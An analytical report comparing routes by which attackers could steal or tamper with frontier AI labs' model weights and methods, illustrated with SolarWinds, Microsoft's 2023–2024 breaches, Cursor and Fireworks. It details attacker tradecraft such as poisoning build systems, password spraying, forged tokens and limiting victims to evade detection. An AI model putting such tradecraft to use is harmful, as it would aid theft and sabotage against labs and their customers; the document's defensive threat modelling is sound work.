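# Supply-chain compromise, intrusion and insiders: how the routes into frontier AI labs compare

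## What attackers want from a frontier lab and the routes they can take

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains models at least as capable as the best existing ones. Rivals, criminals and foreign intelligence services want to obtain or sabotage what these companies have. Some of it is stored on the labs' own computers, some is held by suppliers, and much is knowledge held by staff. An attacker can come in through a supplier, break into the lab's systems directly, log in with a stolen credential or work through someone who already has access. The route a lab should worry about most depends on how much money and effort each takes, how soon the lab would notice and what the attacker would gain.

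### Three goals

The most discussed target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever holds the file containing them can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on the weights because they are the product of nearly everything expensive in developing a model. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, figures that newer models have long since passed. Anyone who wants to reproduce such weights has to pay for the computing power, gather the data and work out the methods. A thief can skip those steps but still needs hardware to run the model, at a cost RAND put below half a cent for about 750 words of text, and the architecture, meaning the model's structure before training, which he might be able to infer from the weights.

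Theft of this kind is also hard to undo, because nobody can recall the copies if the thief publishes the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by independent experts, points out that a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain its developer.

An attacker may instead want algorithmic insights, the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), finds these insights in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's expertise, and identifies 44 ways an attacker could try to obtain them. Some insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and a visitor could pick one up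 by glancing at a screen. The attacker would still have to train a model using the insight, so the lab would lose part of its lead but not the model itself.

Tampering differs from theft because the attacker wants the lab to keep using the model. Bengio and colleagues define tampering as secretly interfering with a system's development to influence its behaviour, and give the example of hidden code that lets an outsider take control. RAND's 2024 study covers theft but not tampering, so its advice on defences applies to tampering only indirectly.

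Investigators have to look for theft and tampering separately. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, had an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models. The finding on tampering deserves less confidence than the finding on access, because the intruder left traces of the access, while the finding on tampering rests on a search that turned up nothing, and the company had detected the intrusion only in the week of the disclosure.

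### Four routes

Supply-chain compromise means reaching a target through software, equipment or a service that it gets from someone else. For example, an attacker compromises the supplier of a firm's accounting program and puts malicious code in a routine update. The firm installs the update because it trusts the supplier, not because it is careless.

An AI lab's supply chain has three parts, each of which exposes the lab differently. The first is outside code that goes into the lab's own software. Programmers download shared code from public registries such as npm and PyPI, and that code runs with whatever permissions the lab's program has. The second is services and equipment that the lab uses but doesn't build into its software, such as cloud computing, code editors, network hardware and chips. Replacing a bad package may take an afternoon, whereas Bengio and colleagues expect that securing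 hardware supply chains would take years. The third is vendors that hold the lab's data or have access to its systems, such as a company that hosts its models or prepares its training data. An attacker who compromises one of these vendors may get what he wants without entering the lab's own network.

Direct intrusion means breaking into the target's own systems from outside, through a flaw or a misconfiguration. In the simplest case, a stranger finds a customer database that a company has left open to the internet without a password. A more technical intrusion hit NEAR AI, which runs AI models for customers, in November 2026. According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), an attacker took over one server through a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. The attacker downloaded the account details of about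 100 users and could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those sent in a confidential mode.

This attack is better classed as an intrusion than a supply-chain compromise, even though NEAR AI did not write SGLang, because nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone planted the flaw. The attacker found a mistake in SGLang and exploited it on a server running the software. If he had first gained access to the SGLang project and added the flaw himself, the same damage would count as supply-chain compromise. The distinction matters because finding a mistake and corrupting a project take very different amounts of work.

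Credential theft means obtaining a password, key or token that lets the attacker log in as a legitimate user. Commonly, an employee follows a link in an email to a false login page and types in a real password. Programs also have credentials, long strings of characters that identify one piece of software to another, and attackers collect these in bulk. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a single campaign that collected more than 50,000 secrets, tokens and keys from over 400 organisations. This route is hard for defenders to detect because a login with a valid key looks like ordinary work.

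An insider is someone who misuses their authorised access, such as a salesman who copies the customer list the week before he joins a competitor. This route doesn't require a software flaw. Insiders at an AI lab may act on their own initiative, or an outside party may recruit them, coerce them or get them hired for the purpose.

### From the foothold to the asset

The first machine or account an attacker controls, called the foothold, tends to be something minor, such as a contractor's laptop, a test server or one programmer's login. From there he looks for wider access, mostly by finding more credentials and learning how the network fits together. Eventually he reaches a machine or account from which he can read or change what he wants. He then either moves a copy out, which security people call exfiltration, or alters it. The time between his entry and the defender's discovery of it is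 called the dwell time.

How much of this sequence an attacker must complete depends on the route and the goal. A researcher who works with the weights every day starts near the end, as does an outsider who breaks into a vendor that already holds the data. For weights, exfiltration may be the hardest part, because the files run to terabytes and RAND thinks their size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Someone can take an insight out of the lab just by remembering it. Tampering involves no exfiltration, so a lab that watches only for large outgoing transfers will miss it.

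Routes are named for how an attack begins. A malicious package on a programmer's computer can steal a password, which the attacker then uses to get into other systems. That attack starts as supply-chain compromise and continues as credential theft, and in the logs the second stage looks like an employee signing in.

In the autumn of 2026, an attacker broke into Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, using an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. Fireworks had exposed the key. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the attacker copied records of coding sessions from storage the two companies shared. Some of those records contained credentials, which the attacker used to get into some of Cursor's internal tools. On October 29, the attacker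 used another stolen credential to place an altered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in the marketplace where Cursor's users get their extensions. The copy stayed there for about eleven hours and tried to install a back door on users' machines. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, puts the number of exposed developers at up to 5,000.

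For Cursor, the attack began with a vendor and continued through stolen credentials. For the developers who installed the extension, it was a supply-chain compromise from the start, with Cursor as the supplier. The attacker also pursued two goals, since he first copied data and then tampered with a product, a copy of Anthropic's extension. Network Security Magazine mentions no breach at Anthropic itself. Anyone counting incidents by route has to pick one of these descriptions and drop the others. A cheap foothold can also lead to a long and expensive search for the asset, so the cost of the first step is a poor guide to the cost of the whole operation.

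### The public record on stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they note other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. A theft could have gone unconfirmed or undisclosed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a lab may not notice, and a lab that does notice may tell only the authorities.

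RAND's 2024 study refers to one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's LLaMA, in March 2023, and the second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Both leaks came from people outside the company to whom the developer had given the model, so nobody had to break in. If the leaks fit any of the four routes, it is the insider route, because these people had authorized access even though they worked elsewhere. The leaks are almost no evidence of how hard it would be to take weights that a lab is trying to keep to itself.

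The nearest thing to a theft since then is the breach at Fireworks, the vendor in the Cursor case. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports two incidents. Fireworks discovered the first on October 6 and attributed it to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. In the second, on October 23 and 24, attackers went through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. According to Fireworks' November 9 notice, as summarised by 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, the attackers reached data that included fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, also mentions partially created models.

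The position of December 2025 needs a modest amendment. Fireworks, a commercial AI company, has acknowledged that intruders reached model weights. But Fireworks is a hosting company, not a frontier lab, the models were incomplete, and reaching weights does not amount to stealing a usable copy. The weights may not have been the target. According to 杨, the attackers wanted access tokens, which they could resell to people who want to run AI models at someone else's expense. No source here documents the theft of a frontier lab's finished model.

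The labs may know more. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to reach their weights. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report on the letters, Alper writes that there are few known cases of stolen weights, a looser claim than "none confirmed", but she names no case.

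Much of what the press calls model theft is distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The copy gains some of the original's abilities, but the weights stay where they are and nobody has to enter the lab's network, so we can learn little about the four routes from distillation.

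The record of past thefts of frontier weights is too thin to show which route succeeds most often. RAND faced this problem in 2024. It interviewed 32 people, including government information security specialists, security staff at frontier AI companies and two insider-threat experts, about which attacks different kinds of attackers could carry out. Some of their testimony concerned real attacks for which no public evidence exists, so outsiders cannot check it.

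The other source of evidence is attacks on technology companies in general. These firms use much of the same cloud services, shared code and office software as the AI labs, so a way into one is often a way into the other. The published cases are a skewed sample because they leave out undiscovered attacks, which makes defences look stronger than they are, especially against the routes that are hardest to detect. The cases are also better evidence about some goals than others. If an attacker read a company's email, that is good evidence that one could learn a lab's methods, but much weaker evidence that one could move terabytes of weights out unnoticed.

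## SolarWinds: a state attack through a software supplier

SolarWinds is a Texas company that sells software for managing computer networks. Its Orion product lets IT staff monitor the machines on their network from one place. In 2020 about 33,000 organisations used it, including many US federal agencies. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, put a back door into Orion's updates and used it to spy on some of those organisations.

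We know a lot about this operation because SolarWinds and two of the victims, Microsoft and the security firm FireEye, testified to Congress. It could easily have stayed secret, because FireEye found the back door while investigating a breach of its own network, and its lawyers had told the company it had no legal duty to disclose that breach, as its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, explained at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021).

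### From the first break-in to the poisoned updates

The attackers were inside SolarWinds' network by January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Nobody has established how they got in. In written answers to the Senate, sent through its law firm DLA Piper, SolarWinds listed three possibilities that its investigators couldn't narrow down. The attackers may have exploited a zero-day (a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in another company's product. They may instead have guessed passwords on a login page open to the internet, or stolen an employee's credential. In each case, the supply-chain compromise began with a direct intrusion or credential theft against the supplier.

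SolarWinds' programmers write Orion as source code, which an automated build system turns into the product that customers install. The attackers interfered with the build system. According to TechTarget, they had access to the development environment for nine months before they tried anything there. They then did a trial run in which they made the system add harmless code to Orion, to check that it would reach the finished product. Mandia dated the trial to October 2019. The Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*, which relies on an investigation by New York's financial regulator, puts it around September.

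On 20 February 2020 the attackers replaced the harmless code with a back door, which SolarWinds then sent out in Orion updates from late March to early June. SolarWinds' *Form 8-K* (2020), the company's first filing on the attack with the US securities regulator, notes that the back door was never in Orion's source code repository. Reviewing every line of the source would therefore not have revealed it. Customers who installed the updates promptly were following standard security advice.

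Once installed, the back door did nothing for about two weeks according to GAO, or 11 days according to Mandia. The delay made anyone who noticed odd network traffic less likely to connect it with the update. The code also looked for nearly 50 security products and tried to shut them down.

FireEye's first clue was an extra entry in its two-step telephone verification for logins. FireEye assigned almost 100 people to the investigation, and they exhausted every other lead before they took apart the Orion server, which held the earliest evidence of the intrusion. Mandia told the Senate committee that an Orion server was the last place anyone would look. The update contained 18,000 files, and the investigators had to read more than a million lines of machine instructions to find the back door.

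FireEye contacted Microsoft in late November 2020 and announced its own breach in early December, five days before SolarWinds disclosed anything. Krebs on Security (2020) reports that the attackers took about 300 of the tools FireEye uses to test its clients' defences. FireEye told SolarWinds about the back door on 12 December, and SolarWinds issued fixes on the 14th and 15th. By then, at least 23 months had passed since the attackers first entered SolarWinds' network, and more than eight since the first poisoned update.

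The US government initially described the attackers as likely Russian and named the SVR in April 2021. Mandia had also concluded that they were Russian, partly because the evidence fitted poorly with Chinese, North Korean or Iranian espionage. George Kurtz, chief executive of CrowdStrike, the security firm SolarWinds had hired, told the senators that he could not corroborate the attribution but had no information against it. Microsoft found no evidence pointing to another country. The case for Russia is strong, but outsiders have to rely largely on the government's word that the SVR was responsible.

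### Choosing a hundred victims out of 18,000

SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed a poisoned version. The White House counted about 100 private companies and nine federal agencies as compromised, according to written testimony by Microsoft's president (Smith, 2021, in *Strengthening the Nation’s Cybersecurity*). Those roughly 109 organizations are about 0.6% of 18,000.

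The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. According to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*, many of the 18,000 downloaded the update without installing it, or installed it on networks with no internet connection. Leaving them out would raise the rate. The 109 include victims the attackers may have reached without Orion, but leave out victims abroad, and Microsoft alone had identified targets in seven other countries. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* used a sample of records of internet address lookups to estimate that fewer than 100 customers had servers that communicated with the attackers. SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, but its estimate is close to the government's.

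The attackers chose their targets after the updates had gone out. The back door sent them information about the system it was on, and they then decided whether to go further. They went no further with the great majority of customers.

Every network the attackers explored gave someone another chance to notice them and trace the intrusion back to Orion. If each victim had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, independently of the others, the operation would stay secret about 90% of the time with 100 victims, but only about once in 66 million times with 18,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and real victims vary widely in how well they watch their networks, but under almost any plausible assumption a spy would want to stop far short of 18,000.

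A single discovery was also enough to expose the back door everywhere. Kurtz testified that the attackers controlled their software from different internet addresses at each victim, so finding them in one network gave investigators little help in the next. The attackers couldn't vary the poisoned update in this way, because SolarWinds was distributing it to everyone. After FireEye found it, Microsoft set its antivirus program to block the back door on customers' machines. Microsoft, FireEye and the internet company GoDaddy also built a switch that disabled it for everyone else.

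The attackers were less careful about which victims they chose. FireEye's business is investigating breaches, and it had responded to more than 1,000 of them in 2020. Few companies were more likely to catch an intruder, but the SVR broke in anyway, presumably because it wanted what FireEye had.

Smith contrasted this restraint with a June 2017 attack, in which another part of the Russian government tampered with an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and damaged 10% of the country's computers. A saboteur may want to reach everyone at once. The SVR could have done similar damage through Orion, which Mandia thought would have been easier than what it did, but that would have ended its spying.

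An attacker who compromises a supplier has little control over where he gains access, because he can only choose among that supplier's customers. Mandia suspected that the SVR had first chosen the organisations it wanted to reach, then listed five or ten suppliers that served them, and picked SolarWinds from the list. If so, it chose well, because network-monitoring software has wide access to the systems around it. But the attack could not reach organisations without Orion, or even all of those that had it. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the back door could not contact the attackers.

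### Victims reached without SolarWinds

The SVR also used routes other than Orion. At the hearing, several senators cited a Wall Street Journal report that about 30% of the campaign's victims had no connection to SolarWinds, a figure that Sudhakar Ramakrishna, SolarWinds' chief executive, called an approximation. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, said these victims "were not accessed through SolarWinds", while Tom Cotton said they weren't using its software. Cotton's claim is stronger, because a company that ran Orion could still have been breached another way, such as through a stolen password. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, gives no percentage for how the attackers got in, but calls the Orion compromise "one of the initial access vectors".

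If the 30% figure applies to the 109 victims the White House counted, about 33 were reached by other means and about 76 through Orion, which is consistent with SolarWinds' estimate of fewer than 100.

Mandia said the most common alternative his investigators saw was password spraying, which Smith explained as trying common passwords against many accounts in the expectation that somebody will be using one of them. Mandia also used the term for trying passwords leaked from other websites. Smith believed the attackers had used up to a dozen ways of getting into networks within a year, including through other suppliers. The SVR used password spraying against Microsoft in 2023.

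The SVR could secretly alter a supplier's build system, yet it also guessed passwords in the same campaign. Perhaps some of its targets didn't use Orion, or perhaps guessing took less effort where it worked. The public evidence doesn't show which, but in either case the SVR chose its route to suit the target.

Once the attackers were inside, the supply-chain attack also came to resemble other intrusions. At FireEye they went straight from the Orion back door to stealing keys and login tokens, then entered the network the way employees did. For 15% of the victims that Microsoft identified, the attackers forged the digital passes that prove a user's identity to a cloud service. For the rest, they obtained credentials by other means. Smith's testimony describes the whole campaign as, at its core, an attack on identity. Even a company that had inspected every software update perfectly would have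 needed a way to detect an intruder with a valid login.

### What the attackers reached at technology companies

Microsoft notified 60 customers that the attackers had compromised them, and half were information and communication technology companies. Smith suggested that the SVR was interested in such firms because some had access to the networks of better-defended government agencies, and because some tracked Russian hackers and it wanted to learn what they knew. Microsoft could only see attacks that reached its cloud services, so its count missed customers whose intruders stayed on their on-premises machines.

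Microsoft was also a victim. According to Microsoft (2021), the attackers first opened a file in one of its source code repositories in late November 2020, around the time FireEye was asking the company for help. Microsoft detected unusual activity in December and secured the accounts involved, but the attackers kept trying to get back in until early January. In nearly all the repositories they entered, they searched for and viewed only a few files. In a small number they went further and in some cases downloaded code, for parts of the Azure cloud service (including some of its security and identity components), the Intune device-management service and the Exchange email program.

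The attackers' search terms suggested they were looking for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Microsoft checked current and past versions of the repositories and found no live production credentials. It also found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data or the systems that run its services, or had used Microsoft to attack anyone else. Smith added that network restrictions had prevented the attackers from modifying any code.

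All of this is Microsoft's own account. As with Hugging Face, the list of what the attackers opened is better evidence than the finding that they went no further, which outsiders cannot check.

At FireEye, the attackers read the emails and documents of particular people, mainly those who worked with the government, and took the testing tools. Mandia said that they searched for keywords, took the documents that matched and left. At SolarWinds, they got into the company's email as well as its build system. The public accounts from these companies show carefully chosen thefts of messages, documents, tools and some source code, most of them probably small in volume.

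### Did it take 1,000 engineers?

Smith told the Senate committee that at least 1,000 very skilled engineers had worked on the campaign. He had already given the number on television, where he also said that Microsoft had assigned 500 of its own engineers to the investigation (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith labels SolarWinds hack ‘largest, most sophisticated attack ever’*, 2021). If the estimate is right, very few organisations could attempt anything similar.

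Smith explained to the senators how Microsoft had estimated the size of the workforce behind the attacks. The company's engineers looked at the attacks on individual victims, judged how much work had gone into each, and considered how many attacks there seemed to be. Microsoft then asked others whether the estimate seemed wrong, and nobody suggested that it was. Smith gave no figures for the intermediate steps, such as how many hours the engineers had allowed per victim or how much they had assumed the attackers reused their work. The estimate depends heavily on both.

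Mandia's account of the FireEye intrusion allows a crude check of Microsoft's estimate of a thousand people. He said the attackers might spend three hours on FireEye's systems one day and a couple more about a week later. Even at five hours a week for each of 100 victims, the total is 500 hours, or the working week of about a dozen people. The rest of the thousand would have to have been working outside the victims' systems, on tasks such as writing and testing the back door and setting up separate servers for each victim. Mandia said that the attackers took four to five months to design the back door after the trial run, and that a lot of people were involved. But the public testimony doesn't account for the difference between a dozen people and a thousand.

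There are other reasons for caution about the size of the attackers' team. Kurtz (2021), in *Testimony on Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threats*, called the campaign notable for its scope and sophistication, but also said it combined concepts and techniques that attackers had used for years. A team that can draw on existing methods needs fewer people than one that has to invent them. Microsoft, as both a victim and the maker of software that the attackers had exploited, also had an interest in the team seeming large, since a breach is easier to excuse when the adversary is enormous. Senator Ron Wyden complained at the hearing that talk of formidable hackers implied that nobody could have protected themselves. Smith himself said that an organisation following five well-known practices, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, would in all likelihood have suffered almost no damage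 even if breached.

I would not put much weight on Microsoft's figure of 1,000. Mandia and Kurtz agreed that the attack required a state, and the two years of preparation and spying support that view. But even if the figure is correct, it covers the whole campaign, including the work inside each victim's network and the break-ins that didn't involve Orion. Compromising SolarWinds itself may have taken a small share of the total effort.

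### What would carry over to a frontier lab

The opening stages of the attack would carry over most easily to AI labs, which also depend on outside software. Ramakrishna warned that the tool the attackers used to alter Orion could work at many other software companies because their build processes are so similar. A lab also has build systems that produce software its customers install, so it could become a compromised supplier, as SolarWinds did, as well as a customer breached through one, as FireEye was.

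The thefts at Microsoft and FireEye are a good guide to how a spy might steal algorithmic insights. An intruder with an employee's login could search a lab's messages and code for a few terms and copy a handful of files. Much of the value of a lab's training code lies in competitors not having it, so Smith's reassurance about Microsoft's stolen source code would not apply to a lab. He argued, perhaps rightly for the security of Azure, that the loss raised no significant security concern, because all Microsoft employees can view the code and the company doesn't depend on its secrecy to keep its products safe.

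The SVR stayed hidden partly by taking little data at a time, which would be hard to do with model weights because they can run to terabytes. The tax authority's server also suggests a defence, though the witnesses disagreed about how much it proves. Wyden argued that agencies should have blocked Orion from contacting the internet, and Ramakrishna confirmed that the product didn't need a connection for its normal work. Mandia replied that his company stages more than 600 mock attacks a year and that a firewall, which controls what traffic may pass in and out of a network, has never stopped one.

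I think Wyden was right about Orion and Mandia was right about networks in general. A back door that has to contact its owner is useless on a machine that can't connect to him, but most of a company's machines need to communicate with something, and an attacker can disguise his traffic as theirs. A lab could plausibly impose strict limits on connections from the few systems that store its weights, but it would have much more trouble doing so for the laptops and chat programs its researchers use to discuss their methods.

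The scale of the operation would carry over least to an attack on an AI lab. The SVR wanted information from many governments and companies, so it was useful to have 18,000 footholds to choose from. Someone who wants the weights of one model needs only the foothold in that model's lab. The extra footholds may not have added much risk of discovery, since the back door sat in thousands of networks for more than eight months before FireEye found it. But a thief with a single target would do better to look for the supplier with the best access to that lab, even one with only a few customers, or to try the lab's passwords first.

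SolarWinds itself is the relevant victim for tampering. The attackers altered its product without touching the source code, and the company shipped the altered version for months. SolarWinds has since begun to build its software on parallel systems, each run by different people, and to compare the results. To avoid detection, an attacker would now have to corrupt every system in the same way. A lab could protect its ordinary software like this, because building a program twice costs little. But training a frontier model twice would add hundreds of millions of dollars, and even without tampering the two runs would be unlikely to produce identical weights, so a difference between them would not show that anyone had interfered.

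## Microsoft, 2023–2024: state break-ins with a stolen key and a guessed password

In 2023 a Chinese group used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. That November, almost three years after FireEye exposed the Orion back door, the SVR got into Microsoft again, this time by guessing a password. The two operations give some idea of what a state can do without corrupting a supplier's product.

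### A guessed password

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for the SVR group behind the SolarWinds attack. Microsoft (2024) said in its first public notice of the new attack that the group had used password spraying, as it had in the SolarWinds campaign. The group guessed the password to an account in an old test environment. The account had no multifactor authentication, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024), so a password alone was enough to log in. The group used the account's permissions to get into Microsoft's corporate email, where it read the mail of senior executives and of staff in security, legal and other departments, and took some messages and attachments.

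Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after the break-in. The group had begun by looking for information about itself, one of the motives Smith had suggested for its attacks on technology companies in 2020.

In 2021, Smith had recommended basic precautions to the senators, including a second proof of identity at login, but Microsoft still had an account that did not require one.

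A large company will struggle to avoid having any account with a common password and no second check. Suppose, as an invented rate, that one account in 10,000 is like this. A company with 100,000 accounts would have about ten on average and almost certainly at least one, while a company with 5,000 would have a 39% chance of having at least one. This calculation treats accounts as independent, but weak ones tend to cluster in neglected places such as test systems. Still, an attacker who will take any account has better odds against a bigger company. A lab with a few thousand accounts has an advantage here, as long as that total includes the accounts that belong to programs and old experiments.

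The group continued its operation after Microsoft detected it. In January Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached source code, AI systems or customers' data. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported in a second notice that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get into other systems, including some source code repositories. Some of the emails contained passwords, keys or similar secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft. The group had also increased its password spraying in February by as much as tenfold from January's already large volume.

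The January notice may have been accurate when Microsoft published it. But the intruders already had the emails, so they could keep working through them after losing access to the account. A dwell time of six or seven weeks therefore understates how long the break-in was useful to the SVR.

### What the SVR gained by each method

The SolarWinds operation took far more preparation than guessing the test account's password, which required no special access or new software. The attackers spent at least 13 months inside SolarWinds' network before they planted the back door, then had to wait for customers to install it. Microsoft described the later attack as a sustained and significant commitment of resources, but that description covers everything the group did, including months of guessing and its work with the stolen secrets. Microsoft also had an interest, as it did in 2021, in making its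 opponent seem formidable.

At Microsoft itself, the easier method seems to have gained the SVR about as much. In 2020 the attackers got some source code but, by Microsoft's account, no live production credentials. In 2023 and 2024 they got executives' email, secrets they could try elsewhere and access to some source code. In its notices, Microsoft did not identify that code or say whether the group copied it, so outsiders cannot closely compare what the group got in the two break-ins.

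The SolarWinds attack had the advantage of reaching many organizations and staying secret for months, whereas the test account gave access to one company, which noticed within weeks.

The SVR also lost more when the Orion back door was discovered than when Microsoft shut the group out of the test account. The back door had taken more than a year to build, and the SVR lost it everywhere at once. At Microsoft, the group lost one password and went on guessing others.

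The comparison makes password guessing look somewhat more effective than it is, because the public hears about the guess that worked and not about the companies where every guess failed. An attacker also can't choose which account will have a weak password. Through luck or persistence, the SVR found one that gave it access to executives' mail.

### A key to almost every mailbox

When someone logs in to an email service, the login system issues a token, a small piece of data that identifies the user to the mail server. The login system signs the token with a secret key, and the mail server checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who steals the key can make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

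A Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts that investigated major cyberattacks, gathered information from 20 organisations for the review.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer email accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021, but postponed doing so. In the same year it stopped replacing its consumer keys, because replacing them by hand had contributed to a major cloud outage. It also had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old. Because of a separate mistake in Microsoft's software, some business and government mailboxes also accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could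 open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations worldwide.

The group used the stolen key to break into only 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, by Microsoft's count. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and several of the accounts there belonged to people preparing the secretary of state's June trip to Beijing. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets to reduce the chance of discovery, much as the SVR did with Orion.

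### How the State Department noticed

The State Department had paid extra for a log that recorded each time an email was opened. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to flag unusual access in that log. They noticed anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the alert went off several times on 16 June. The activity could have been innocent, and the alert had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

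Microsoft first assumed the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised someone's device. The company took ten days to work out that they were forging tokens. When it cancelled the key, the group almost immediately tried to trick its victims into giving up their logins.

The earliest access Microsoft identified was in mid-May, about a month before the State Department raised the alarm. The Board heard that Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion might have begun earlier. Few if any of the other victims had bought the more detailed log. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft a week after the State Department's discovery, and couldn't check what the intruders had read.

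Nobody noticed the theft of the key itself. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how it happened, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and had not confirmed any of them when the Board finished its review. In September 2023 the company announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records what a program was doing when it failed. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024.

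Microsoft suspects that the stolen key is connected to an earlier break-in. In April 2020 it bought Affirmed Networks, a networking company, and it believes Storm-0558 had already compromised an engineer's device there. Microsoft gave the engineer a login to its own network without discovering the compromise. Between April and August 2021, the group used the engineer's access to read documents about Microsoft's login systems. No direct evidence links this intrusion to the key. If the group did take the key then, it had the key for about two years before anyone knew.

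The Board advised large companies to check the firms they buy for existing intruders. A frontier lab that acquires a start-up faces the same problem, and the start-up may have had little reason to expect an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

The State Department could catch Storm-0558 using the stolen key because a signing key is only useful on systems that trust it. A lab that missed the copying of its model weights might not get another chance to detect the theft, because the thief can run the model on his own hardware, where the lab has no logs to check.

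### The Board's verdict

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and should never have happened. It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and recommended that the company consider delaying new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements. The board also found that other cloud companies already had protections that could have blocked or detected the attack.

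The Board learned about those protections partly from Microsoft's competitors, including Amazon, Google and Oracle, which had reason to present themselves well. The findings about Microsoft are harder to dispute because many rest on what the company itself told the Board. The FBI and CISA judged Storm-0558 highly sophisticated, which is consistent with the Board's verdict because a skilled group can still depend on its victim's mistakes.

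Microsoft was an easier target than its size and expertise suggest. It sells security products and tracks both groups, yet the SVR got in through a forgotten account and Storm-0558 used an outdated key. The cases are good evidence that a state can get into a large company that makes ordinary errors, but weaker evidence of how a state would fare against a lab that had avoided those errors.

### One intrusion or 22 supplier failures

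Storm-0558's operation was an intrusion into Microsoft that relied on a stolen credential. It was also a supply-chain compromise of the State Department, because the attackers reached the department's email through a service it bought from Microsoft. They did not alter any product, so the SolarWinds remedy of checking how software is built would not have helped.

Stronger passwords would not have helped the customers either, because a forged token bypasses the login page. The FBI told Don Bacon, a congressman whose personal email the group read, that he had done nothing wrong. Customers could, however, log more activity and check the logs closely, which is how the State Department discovered the break-in.

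As with Cursor, the count depends on how the incident is described. It can be counted as one intrusion or as 22 organisations that lost email through a supplier.

Storm-0558 may have a long history of breaking into companies to reach others. Google told the Board it had linked at least one entity tied to the group to the attackers behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, and to a 2011 theft from RSA. RSA supplied devices that generated login codes for tens of millions of people, and the thieves took secret keys used to produce those codes.

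A frontier lab that rents email, messaging or computing power is exposed in the same way the State Department was. The stolen key could also have opened other Microsoft cloud applications and some made by other companies, though Microsoft is confident that the group used it only for email. A lab can reduce this exposure by keeping its most valuable files off services that accept an outside company's tokens, but it could hardly do the same for researchers' everyday conversations.

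### The break-in at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, according to two people who spoke anonymously. Their account appears in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

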